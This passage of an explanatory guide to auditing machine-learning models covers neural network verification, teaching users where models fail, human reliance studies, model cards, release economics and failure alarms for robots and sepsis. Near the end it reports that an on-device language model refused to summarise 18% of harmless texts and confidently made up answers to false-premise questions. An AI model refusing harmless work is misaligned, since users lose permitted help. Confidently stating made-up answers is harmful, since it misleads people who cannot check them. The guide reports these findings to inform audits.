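| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel, by 1 step of 255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Every pixel, by 1 to 15 steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |
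| Objects in a room | 0.5–7.4 million | Camera position, by about 0.01 mm, or angle | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3–0.9 million | Slant, through a generator | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Distance to a vehicle ahead | 0.5–68 million | Distance and surroundings, through a generator | 8 | 12 | 1 |

Whether a verifier can handle a network depends on more than the network's size. One verifier settled every task for a network with 138 million parameters, but not every task for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply values together in ways that are hard to bound tightly. The organisers of the transformer tasks had also removed the easy cases. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these tasks. However, the judges counted ten of its answers on other tasks as wrong, and the transformer set contains almost no known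 counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

The aircraft network comes closest to what a user needs. Its inputs are a few quantities that describe the aircraft's situation, so a proof about a range of them is easy to understand. Some of these proofs originally took days, and the competition allowed about two minutes for each.

Verifiers can also prove that a model stays correct under real-world changes to images, but mostly over tiny ranges. In the room task, the proofs cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns of about 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a robot's camera shakes. The digit and vehicle tasks cover larger changes by joining a generator to the network under test and verifying both as one. AuditAI's developers considered this approach impractical in 2021, but verifiers can now carry it out for networks of up to 68 million parameters. The proofs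 still cover only images that the generator can produce.

Proving that a language model is correct on all possible inputs is infeasible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier which can only query the model may have to try them all. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts that are ten pieces long. A proof therefore has to cover a narrower set of texts with a structure that the verifier can exploit.

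*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checked whether the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 keeps predicting the same next word when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. It certified 40% of 50 samples for changes of up to 0.002. It had certified 54% with a safety factor of 1.5, but some of those certificates were false, so the researchers raised the factor until no more false ones appeared, at 2. Because they chose the factor by testing, the result is closer to a strong test than to a proof. The certificates also cover changes to numbers rather than words, so a user can't tell which rewordings are covered.

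The competition included a more practical task with text. An existing language model turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers rewrote each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers. The winner proved 418 of the 1,080 boxes safe and found counterexamples in the other 662. As with AuditAI, the proof covers only what happens after another model has encoded the input. A counterexample may not correspond to any sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

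Verifiers are programs, so they have bugs too. The judges counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the model rounds numbers, so an input very close to the limit can get a different answer from the one the verifier proved. An auditor can reduce these risks by running two independent verifiers and searching each certified range for counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

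## Telling non-expert users where the model fails

By this stage, the audit of the photo classifier has produced error rates for several conditions, a list of groups with many errors, and some proofs. Users will remember a few of these findings at most, so the auditor has to choose which ones to pass on and how to word them. The auditor also has to check whether users then make better decisions, because even a clear and accurate warning can fail to change what they do.

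A warning that the model fails under some condition helps only if users can recognise that condition and have something better to do than accept the model's answer. If the model fails on dark photos, for example, users can notice that a photo is dark and look at it themselves. A warning based on the values in the network's last layer is no use to them, even if it predicts errors well, because they can't see those values.

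### Which patterns are worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for ranking failure patterns. (An LLM is a large language model.) For the group of inputs that fit a pattern, they calculate

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{all wrong answers}}, \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{right answers in the group}}$$

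Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall within the pattern. The night photos contain 40 of the classifier's 50 errors, so their coverage is 80%. The classifier got 40 night photos wrong and 60 right, so their error ratio is 40/60, or 0.67.

| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any photo | 50 | 950 | 100% | 0.05 |
| Night | 40 | 60 | 80% | 0.67 |
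| Night, street lamp in view | 21 | 9 | 42% | 2.33 |
| Night, street lamp in view, rain | 6 | 0 | 12% | None |

"Night" is the best of the four patterns to teach users, because it is a single word and covers most of the errors. A warning about every photo would cover all the errors, but the classifier gets 19 photos in 20 right, so users would soon ignore the warning. Adding the street lamp to the pattern raises the error rate within it but leaves out nearly half of the night errors.

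Both measures have a weakness. Coverage depends on the mix of photos in the test, and would rise from 80% to 97% if half the photos showed night scenes. The error ratio is undefined when a model gets everything in a group wrong, because the formula then divides by zero. Stringham and colleagues left one kind of maths problem out of their analysis because a model never solved it, although users would need that warning most. The ordinary error rate, 40% for night photos, gives the same information without dividing by zero.

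The researchers treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, or at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. They recommend setting the cut-off with the people affected, since a lower ratio could matter in medicine. One way is to set it at the break-even point, where the error ratio equals *G*/*L*, the gain from a right answer divided by the loss from a wrong one. In the assembly-line game, that is 4/16 = 0.25, or one wrong answer for every four right ones. A cut-off of 0.5 suits a task in which a wrong answer loses only twice what a right one gains.

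A warning's value also depends on what users would do without it. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) first recorded when people chose to use a model's answers. Their program, IntegrAI, then searched for groups of inputs where a different choice would have reduced errors the most. If users of the photo classifier already check every dark photo, a warning about night photos adds little. Telling them they can stop checking daytime photos might help more.

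### Lessons with practice and feedback

Mozannar and colleagues tried teaching such patterns in two tasks. In one, people had help from an image model in deciding whether a blurred picture of a road contained a traffic light. In the other, they had help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, in answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Everyone first read a card about the model. For the traffic-light task, the card gave the model's accuracy on average and under particular conditions, such as 62% for pictures with one to four lights.

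Some participants then took a series of short lessons, each about one group of inputs:

1. The participant answers an example and can choose to use the model's answer.
2. The program reveals whether the participant and the model were right.
3. The participant reads a description of the whole group, the accuracy of people and of the model on it, and a recommendation to use or ignore the model there. More examples are available to look through.

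At the end, participants repeated the lessons whose examples they had got wrong. The table shows their accuracy on new examples.

| | Traffic lights | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with model | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with model, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with model and a recommendation on each example | 81.4% | 69.8% |
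| Both lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons helped with traffic lights, and the gain of 5.4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants who took the lessons also used the model's answer more often, 25.5% of the time instead of 16.5%. They may have learned when to trust the model as well as when to ignore it.

It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. Another set of participants practised on examples from groups that Domino had found, with feedback but no descriptions. They scored 80.4%, which is too close to both 77.2% and 82.6% to tell whether the descriptions made a difference.

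On the MMLU questions, the lessons made no difference. The recommendations seemed to make performance worse, but the drop could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. Mozannar and colleagues point to the large gap between people and the model, and note that GPT-3.5's explanations often included statements of uncertainty, so participants already had some warning.

The gap matters because ignoring a model helps only if the person can do better alone. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on one subject, and a person working alone is right 53% of the time. Heeding the warning and answering without help then lowers that person's accuracy by 7 percentage points. Even when a pattern just reaches the cut-off of 0.5, the model gets two in three of the questions it covers right, which is more than the average participant did alone.

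### Were there patterns to teach?

Another possible reason the lessons had failed with the language model was that its errors were too scattered to describe. Stringham and colleagues checked this with questions that people had already sorted by topic. MathCAMPS has 4,900 school maths problems sorted by 49 curriculum standards, and MMLU's questions are sorted by subject.

GPT-3.5 had five topics in MathCAMPS with an error ratio of at least 0.5, and together they accounted for 37.6% of its errors there. It had two such topics among the health subjects in MMLU, with 36.7% of the errors. Its error ratio was also at least 0.5 in every maths subject in MMLU, so the lesson there is not to use it for maths. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one such topic in MathCAMPS, with 11.2% of its errors, so a user who learned that topic would still be unprepared for almost nine in ten of them.

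The researchers then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover the known topics from the errors. A language model scored how well each method's descriptions matched the known topics, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its scores agreed closely with a human judge's. The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and ask what they had in common. Its average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 across seven combinations of model and question set, while IntegrAI never scored above 3.25.

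Descriptions that scored 4 generally had enough detail to teach from, while those that scored 3 often left out something important. For example, "requires addition of fractions" scored 3 against a topic that covers all four operations with fractions. A user who learned only that description might go on trusting the model to divide fractions. Poor descriptions may therefore partly explain why the earlier lessons failed. The test doesn't measure how many false patterns each method produces, and those could mislead users too.

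### Predicting failure and making better decisions

Team accuracy, the accuracy of people working with a model, depends on both whether they know when the model is unreliable and whether they can solve the problem without it. Stringham and colleagues therefore measured only the first. Using questions and descriptions from the earlier MMLU experiment, they asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. The participants then studied the descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and answered again for the same questions.

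Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at anticipating the model's failures after the lesson. The average improvement was large compared with the differences between people, and very unlikely to be due to chance. People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others. But at least one participant was right only 25% of the time afterward.

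The results for single subjects show how teaching can backfire:

| Subject | Right before teaching | Right after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Nearly all the subjects where people improved were named in the descriptions. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied a description to questions it didn't fit. An auditor should therefore test a warning on inputs outside the pattern it describes as well as inside it. Someone who reads that the photo classifier fails "in poor light" might also reject its labels for photos taken on a cloudy afternoon.

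This experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from its statistics. It had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without a lesson, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions again. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried a recruitment website, but only two of the six people in that pilot clearly understood the task. Mozannar and colleagues recruited from the same website, so differences between the participants could explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

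An organisation needs to measure both whether people can predict the model's failures and whether they make good decisions. If they can't predict the failures, the warning needs rewriting. If they can but still make poor decisions, a clearer warning won't help, and they need another source of help, such as a colleague, a reference book or a better photo. Stringham and colleagues call this an open problem for people who can't do the task themselves.

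### Descriptions next to the answer

A designer can display a failure pattern whenever it applies instead of teaching it in advance. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tried this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, naming what a satellite image shows, and identifying birds. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and descriptions of the AI's weaknesses.

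The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors. Each participant labelled 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items from one weak group and one of five from another. In the review task, the weak groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker. When an item came from a weak group, participants in the third condition saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

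On the reviews and the birds, people with the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone. On the satellite images, the two groups did not clearly differ, and people were already right about 90% of the time without help. But overall accuracy was not clearly higher with the descriptions than with the AI's answers alone in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

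The woodpecker task provides the best evidence that descriptions can help people catch errors. Participants could tell the two kinds apart when they worked alone, but did much worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers. With the descriptions, their accuracy recovered. In the review task, people with descriptions mainly did better on the ordinary items, where no description appeared. They seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a reason to trust the AI, which was correct here but would be a mistake with a real model whose untested conditions also come without a warning.

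The reviews also show that people may not know how to use an accuracy figure. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Participants didn't take advantage of this. Telling them to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than giving them a percentage. Cabrera and colleagues recommend descriptions that are actionable, simple and limited to common or serious failures.

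Later summaries have made the results sound stronger. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of studies of how people respond to AI errors, reports that these descriptions improved error checking and appropriate reliance "across three domains". In the experiments, the descriptions clearly increased the share of the AI's errors that people corrected in only one of the six weak groups.

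### Explaining limits before use

The most recent large test of introductions is less encouraging. For *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) recruited 418 people in the UK, matching the population by age, sex and region. Each participant looked at 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score for that result, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. For each case, they rated their trust in the result and estimated its accuracy.

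Participants received one of five introductions. One had no example results, one had two confident results, one had two unconfident results, and one had a result of each kind. The fifth matched the fourth but added that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's answer. The researchers also divided the cases into five sets of 15, which differed in how often the AI was right, and gave each participant one set.

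The researchers measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and several measures of how accurate the AI had been. Disclosing the limitation had a small and inconsistent effect. Compared with the introduction without examples, it made a clear difference to trust calibration in three of six analyses. Positive and negative examples made no noticeable difference. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in trust calibration, and the introduction explained only about 3% more. The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved as people worked through the 15 cases.

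The researchers take the 31% as a sign that people noticed how good the AI was, but part of it would appear even if nobody had noticed. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70 out of 100. If the AI was right on 70% of one set and 50% of another, the distance between trust and accuracy is 0 for the first set and 20 for the second, so the set explains all the variation although nobody reacted to it. The trust ratings themselves don't have this problem, and the set explained 6.4% of their variation and the introduction another 5.4%. The set clearly affected calibration scores far more than the introduction did, but it may not have affected trust much more.

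The limitation was also hard to use, because participants learned that small changes could alter an answer but not which of the 15 answers were likely to be wrong. If an audit had found that the model was often wrong on lesions partly covered by hair, a warning about that would have given them something to look for. The experiment therefore shows that a general admission of weakness does little, but not whether a specific one would do more. It also measured only ratings, so participants did not have to decide whether to see a doctor.

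People using a model outside an experiment may learn even less from experience. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 conversations with chatbots and found that in 79% of the failures, the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. Some of these users may have noticed and left, but many probably didn't notice. When the researchers replaced the answers with ones from newer models, there were far fewer failures, but most were still invisible in this sense. Lessons with feedback give users the right answer soon after a mistake, which ordinary use often doesn't.

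### General notices and warnings on single answers

The easiest warning to add is a fixed line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* describes a trial in which 186 medical students diagnosed three written cases and then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that contradicted their diagnoses. Only some students saw the warning, and Blanchard and colleagues report that it made no difference to how far students followed the advice. Each case fitted both diagnoses, so the trial measured how readily students deferred to the advice, not whether they could catch an error.

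A stronger notice can make people more cautious without helping them judge which advice to trust. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate numbers from images, first alone and then with a language model's advice. It compared a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that left people to work out the answer themselves. These measures reduced overreliance but generally didn't improve people's ability to accept good advice and reject bad advice. In some situations, participants became more confident after making the wrong choice.

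Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them is a poor way to test it. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate from 1 to 5 how much a disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.40 for a disclaimer in bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. One respondent said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. The study is very small, but it suggests that auditors should observe what people do instead of asking them.

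General training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician reports on a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct suggestions. The course didn't stop the errors from lowering scores. It may have reduced their effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

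Information attached to a single answer can do more, especially if it helps people check the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a language model's responses. People relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself.

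The best kind of support seems to depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave participants an AI that was right on six out of ten questions and counted how many of its errors the participants corrected.

| Support shown with the AI's answer | Visual puzzles | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's probability for each possible answer | 37.5% | 35.0% |
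| An explanation by a language model | 16.2% | 47.5% |

With only 20 people in each group, the difference on the visual puzzles could be due to chance. The probabilities and explanations for those puzzles also came from different models. People given explanations answered 72.5% of the logic questions correctly, more than the AI did alone, but even the best-supported group missed more than half of the AI's errors.

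No study here compares general notices, lessons and warnings on single answers in the same task, so any ranking is tentative. General notices have the weakest support. Lessons with feedback clearly succeeded once, in a task where people could do well without the model. Warnings that name a condition have helped people catch some kinds of error but not others. For the photo classifier, a sensible combination would be a few practice photos from day and night, then a short warning next to every dark photo. People would learn what the warning means during practice, and wouldn't have to remember the lesson later because the warning would remind them.

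### Do people read model cards?

Developers often publish an audit's findings in a model card, a document that describes what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it shouldn't be used. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examines the cards of 18 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Half of the cards had more than about 1,040 words, but six had no information on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

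Most model cards don't seem to be written with ordinary users in mind. Puhlfürß (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, notes that their readers are often developers and finds that the cards concentrate on capabilities and reliability while neglecting matters such as fairness and user autonomy. The experts interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) all doubted that an analyst without technical training would understand a card or know how to act on it. They also found the standard card too wordy to skim. Their doubts are opinions about what other people would understand, so they are weaker evidence than a test with those people.

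Researchers have tested some similar documents with non-experts. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compares a short card about the risks and benefits of an AI system with a full report, in an experiment with 235 people, 105 of them members of the public. People with the card worked faster and did better on the task. The paper also cites research in which plainer terms and arrows showing the reading order helped non-experts understand a table of a model's right and wrong answers.

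Researchers have also tested labels for medical AI that resemble those on food packaging. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports two experiments that measured which information on simulated labels for a heart device increased trust and acceptance among 340 American patients. A developer who chose a label's wording by these measures could end up with one that people trust too much. An auditor needs to know whether patients trust the device less in situations where it is less reliable.

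Patients interviewed for *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* wanted to know about accuracy and limitations, and wanted risks such as false positives explained in context. Several expected their clinician to talk them through the label. The clinician would then be the reader who most needs to understand it, and may also be a non-expert in machine learning.

There is little direct evidence on how many ordinary users open a model card or what they do differently afterwards. Until there is more, developers shouldn't count a card as a warning to users. A card is useful as a record for engineers, buyers and regulators, and as the source for a much shorter message to users.

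### From an audit table to three sentences

Suppose the audit of the photo classifier ends with this table, which includes the 20 photos taken in fog:

| Condition | Photos | Errors | Error rate, 95% range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 10 | 0.6% to 2.0% | Operating region |
| Night | 100 | 40 | 30.9% to 49.8% | Failure region |
| Night, street lamp in view | 30 | 21 | 52.1% to 83.3% | Part of the failure region |
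| Fog | 20 | 2 | 2.8% to 30.1% | Undecided |

A message to users could read:

> In daylight, this program gets about 1 photo in 100 wrong, so you can normally accept its answer. After dark, it gets about 40 in 100 wrong, so you should check those photos yourself. You should also check photos taken in fog, because we don't yet know how well the program works on them.

Each sentence names a condition that people can see and tells them what to do. The first sentence also gives them a reason not to reject the classifier altogether after a night of mistakes. The message leaves out the overall accuracy of 95% because it hides the problem at night, and the street lamp because mentioning it wouldn't change the advice.

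The ranges are missing because at night a user should look at the photo whether the error rate is 31% or 50%. In fog, the uncertainty does affect the advice, so the third sentence describes it in words. Giving the measured error rate of 10% would imply more certainty than 20 photos can support.

Before using the message, the auditor should test it on people like the intended users. Half would read it and half wouldn't, and all would decide whether to accept the classifier's labels for new photos taken by day, at night, in fog and at dusk. The auditor would count the wrong labels they accept and the right ones they reject, separately for each condition. If people disagree about whether a photo taken at dusk counts as "after dark", the message needs a clearer rule, such as "if the street lights are on".

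## Deciding whether, where and how to release the model

The audit found that the photo classifier fails at night, so someone has to decide whether and how to release it. They can release it for all photos, restrict it to daytime photos, have it return no answer for doubtful photos, send those photos to a person, repair the model and audit it again, or withhold it. The best choice depends on how often each condition occurs in use, how much harm an error causes, and what people can do instead of using the model.

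### What each choice earns

Suppose 40% of the photos in use are night photos, and the payoffs are those of the assembly-line game: +4 cents for accepting a right label, −16 for a wrong one and 0 for setting it aside. A day photo then earns 3.78 cents on average and a night photo loses 4. Accepting every label earns

$$0.6 \times 3.78 - 0.4 \times 4 = 0.67$$

cents a photo. Switching the model off at night earns 0.6 × 3.78 = 2.27 cents, more than three times as much, but leaves 40% of the photos without a label.

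A paid reviewer could label those photos. If the reviewer is right 98% of the time, each label is worth 3.6 cents before subtracting the reviewer's pay. The table compares two rates of pay.

| Choice | Photos labelled | Cents per photo, if a review costs 2 cents | If a review costs 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every label | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Switch the model off at night | 60% | 2.27 | 2.27 |
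| Model by day, person at night | 100% | 2.91 | 1.71 |
| Person labels everything | 100% | 1.60 | −1.40 |
| Withhold the model, label nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A person should label the night photos if each review costs less than 3.6 cents, the break-even price. Labelling is therefore worthwhile at 2 cents but not at 5 cents.

These figures assume that the reviewer looks at the photo properly, but a reviewer who sees the model's label first may just agree with it. Suppose the reviewer catches half of the model's night errors, slightly more than the best-supported people did in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues. The labels are then right 80% of the time, which is the break-even point, so the reviews earn nothing and still cost 2 cents each. It is safer to have reviewers label the photo before they see the model's answer. There must also be enough reviewers. With 10,000 photos a day and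 10 seconds for each review, the night photos alone take 11 hours of work a day.

Leaving a photo unlabelled may also cause harm. If the classifier stops a factory vehicle when a person is in its way, switching the classifier off while the vehicle keeps moving could be worse than using it, so the vehicle would have to stop or slow down too.

The owner should compare a repair with cheaper choices, such as switching the current model off at night. A perfect classifier would earn 4 cents a photo, 1.73 cents more than that choice. For a million photos a year, the owner should therefore pay at most about $17,300 per year for a repair and a new audit if the alternative is no labels at night. Withholding the model makes sense if no condition is above the break-even point, as when a wrong label costs 400 cents, or if nobody can keep the model within the conditions where it works.

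### Conditions without enough evidence

Based on the 20 fog photos, the model's error rate in fog could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. At 3%, accepting a fog label earns 3.4 cents, and at 30% it loses 2 cents. The owner can't tell which is closer, so they should treat fog like night until there is more evidence.

After release, a person could label the first 200 fog photos without seeing the model's labels for them. If the model got 20 wrong, the range for its error rate would narrow to between 7% and 15%. That is below the 20% at which accepting the model's labels stops being worthwhile, but it would not show that the model meets a 10% threshold. The owner would need more photos or a better model to show that.

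The original test had no photos of snow, and some conditions don't even have a name. The safest general rule is to allow the model only in conditions that it has passed, because banning it only from those it has failed would allow it in every unlisted condition. The safer rule is harder to enforce, since software has to recognise an ordinary day, not just darkness. A light sensor can switch the classifier off at dusk but can't detect fog, so the designer might add a weather report or ask users to check.

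### Refusing doubtful inputs

Restricting the model to daytime photos loses the correct answers it gives on 60 of every 100 night photos. Filtering by confidence instead would keep some of them. Many models give a confidence score with each answer, and the designer can make the model abstain, or give no answer, when the score is below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors but also fewer answers.

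Suppose the designer ranks 100 night photos by the classifier's confidence and tries several thresholds. Day photos are always accepted in this invented example.

| Night photos answered | Errors among them | Share of all photos answered | Cents per photo, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 2.27 |
| 30 | 1 | 72% | 2.67 |
| 50 | 4 | 80% | 2.75 |
| 70 | 14 | 88% | 2.27 |
| 100 | 40 | 100% | 0.67 |

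Answering 50 is the best of these. At 70, the accepted night labels are right 80% of the time overall, but the last 20 photos added 10 right answers and 10 errors, which cancelled the net benefit of the first 50. The designer should lower the threshold only as long as the *additional* answers are right more than 80% of the time.

The designer needs one set of labelled photos to choose the threshold and another to measure the result. They should also measure the result separately for each group of people, since a stricter threshold can affect groups differently, as it did in the police face search.

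Confidence scores help only if wrong answers tend to get lower ones. In *PAGER*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict quantities and found regions where the model's uncertainty was low but its error was not low. On four simple test functions, they sorted inputs by risk and measured what share of those in the safer categories had errors among the largest fifth. Sorting by uncertainty alone gave 5% to 14%. Adding a measure of how well an input fitted the training data reduced this to between 0% and 12%, so some large errors were still missed.

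Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have similar limits. Even the perfect detector that Guérin and colleagues simulated missed errors on familiar pictures, and AuditAI's input check can accept a photo that no proof covers. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, attach a trust score to each prediction and report that their detection works only within a range, which a test on each dataset can identify beforehand. Anyone who plans to rely on such a detector should therefore audit it along with the model, using the kinds of input it is supposed to stop.

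### An on-device model whose errors look right

Some language models run on a phone or laptop, often with no other program or person checking the answers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the version of Apple's on-device model that outside developers can put in their apps. Apple's published results are for a different version, adapted to particular tasks, which those developers can't use. An audit before release should test the exact version users will get.

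The researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. On factual questions its average rating was 98.8, although at least two-thirds of its answers were wrong. Its confidence was no higher when it was right, so no confidence threshold would have helped screen out the wrong answers.

They then compared 858 right and 2,161 wrong answers, all with a stated confidence of at least 80, on 15 features visible to a user, such as length, readability and cautious wording. Given one right and one wrong answer, a program trained on these features picked the right one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures for three other small models were between 54% and 64%, so the problem is not unique to Apple's model. No people took part, and someone who knows the subject might still recognise a false statement, but the way an answer is written gives almost no help to someone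 who doesn't already know the answer.

The model also confidently made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist, but refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts. Adjusting a single setting for caution would fix one of these problems but make the other worse.

Asking the same question several times worked better. The researchers had the model answer five times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and withheld the answer if the five disagreed too much. Their percentages correspond to these counts for 103 factual questions:

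| | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 103 | 44 | 59 |
| With the check | 29 | 24 | 5 |

The check raised the accuracy of the app's answers from 42.7% to 82.8%, but the app would answer only 28.2% of the questions. The check stopped 54 of the 59 wrong answers and 20 of the 44 right ones. If a right answer earns 4 cents and a wrong one loses 16, the model goes from losing 7.5 cents a question to earning about 0.2. That profit is uncertain, because 24 right answers out of 29 are compatible with a true accuracy between 65% and 92%.

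With the check, confident made-up answers to 76 questions with a false premise fell from 57 to 2. Part of that improvement must come from the program answering so few questions, since one that never answered would have given none. The check also takes about five times as much computing, which drains a phone's battery, and it can't catch a mistake the model makes the same way every time. Pandey and colleagues did not record which build of the model they tested, so their exact figures may not apply to the current one.

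### Alarms before a robot fails

A robot's mistake takes time to unfold, so an alarm can come early enough to stop it. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network to robots controlled by models that turn camera pictures and written instructions into movements. At each step, the network reads some of the model's internal values, calculates a failure score, and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The researchers trained it on the steps before each failure and left out the steps after, which would mostly teach it to recognize the result of a failure, such as a dropped bowl.

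The threshold had to meet two limits at once: a maximum rate of false alarms on successful attempts and a minimum share of failures caught in time. If no threshold could be shown to meet both, the method gave none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. This is useful to someone deciding on a release, because they learn in advance that the monitor can't do what they need. An older method always gave a threshold, but it met its false-alarm target in at most 71% of runs on familiar tasks and 21% on new ones.

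The new method's limits on false alarms and missed failures held in every certified run on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of certified runs and the missed-failure limit in 57% to 90%. The mathematical guarantee does not cover new tasks because it assumes that the robot's future attempts resemble those used to set the threshold.

On new tasks with a real robot, the monitor caught about 26% of failures in time, averaged over false-alarm rates of up to 40%. Random alarms would catch at most about 20%, so the monitor is a weak basis for leaving a robot unsupervised on new tasks. In some examples, pausing the robot after an alarm and nudging its arm rescued the attempt, but the researchers did not measure how often this works.

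How much an alarm means depends on how common failures are. If a share π of attempts fail, the monitor catches at least a share β of those failures, and it gives false alarms on at most a share α of the successes, then

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm}) \ \ge\ \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

Suppose a robot fails in one attempt in ten, and the monitor catches 80% of failures but gives false alarms on 20% of successes. The share of alarms that are correct is then 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, so about two alarms in three could be false. In the experiments, the guaranteed share was between 58% and 71%, and it would be lower for a robot that rarely fails.

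Two other projects try to make such alarms earlier or more reliable. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result of a movement that the robot has proposed but not yet carried out. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains its detector on variations of the scene and the instruction, and finds that varying both together makes the detector more reliable than varying either one alone.

### A sepsis model in a new hospital

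A model that tests well in one place may not work as well in another. Epic, which makes hospital records software, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, although little was publicly known about its performance. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

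Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher score 63% of the time. Epic's own figures were between 76% and 83%. At an alert setting within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and still raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays, and the model gave false alarms in about 17% of the others. By the formula for robot alarms, 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

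Epic objected that the study had left out the adjustment a hospital should make before using the model. That is a fair point about introducing the model, but it also means that a hospital couldn't know what to expect from the developer's figures without local work. The hospital can run a silent trial, comparing predictions that staff don't see with what happens to the patients. At Michigan's rate, a trial of 1,000 stays would include about 66 cases of sepsis. If the model caught 22 of them, the true share of cases it catches would probably lie between 23% and 45%. The trial would therefore have been enough to show that the model missed more than half of the cases before any doctor had relied on it.

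### Updates that break what users have learned

Sagar and colleagues found that repairing a model can move its failures to other conditions, so the old audit doesn't cover the repaired model. What users have learned about the original model may no longer hold either.

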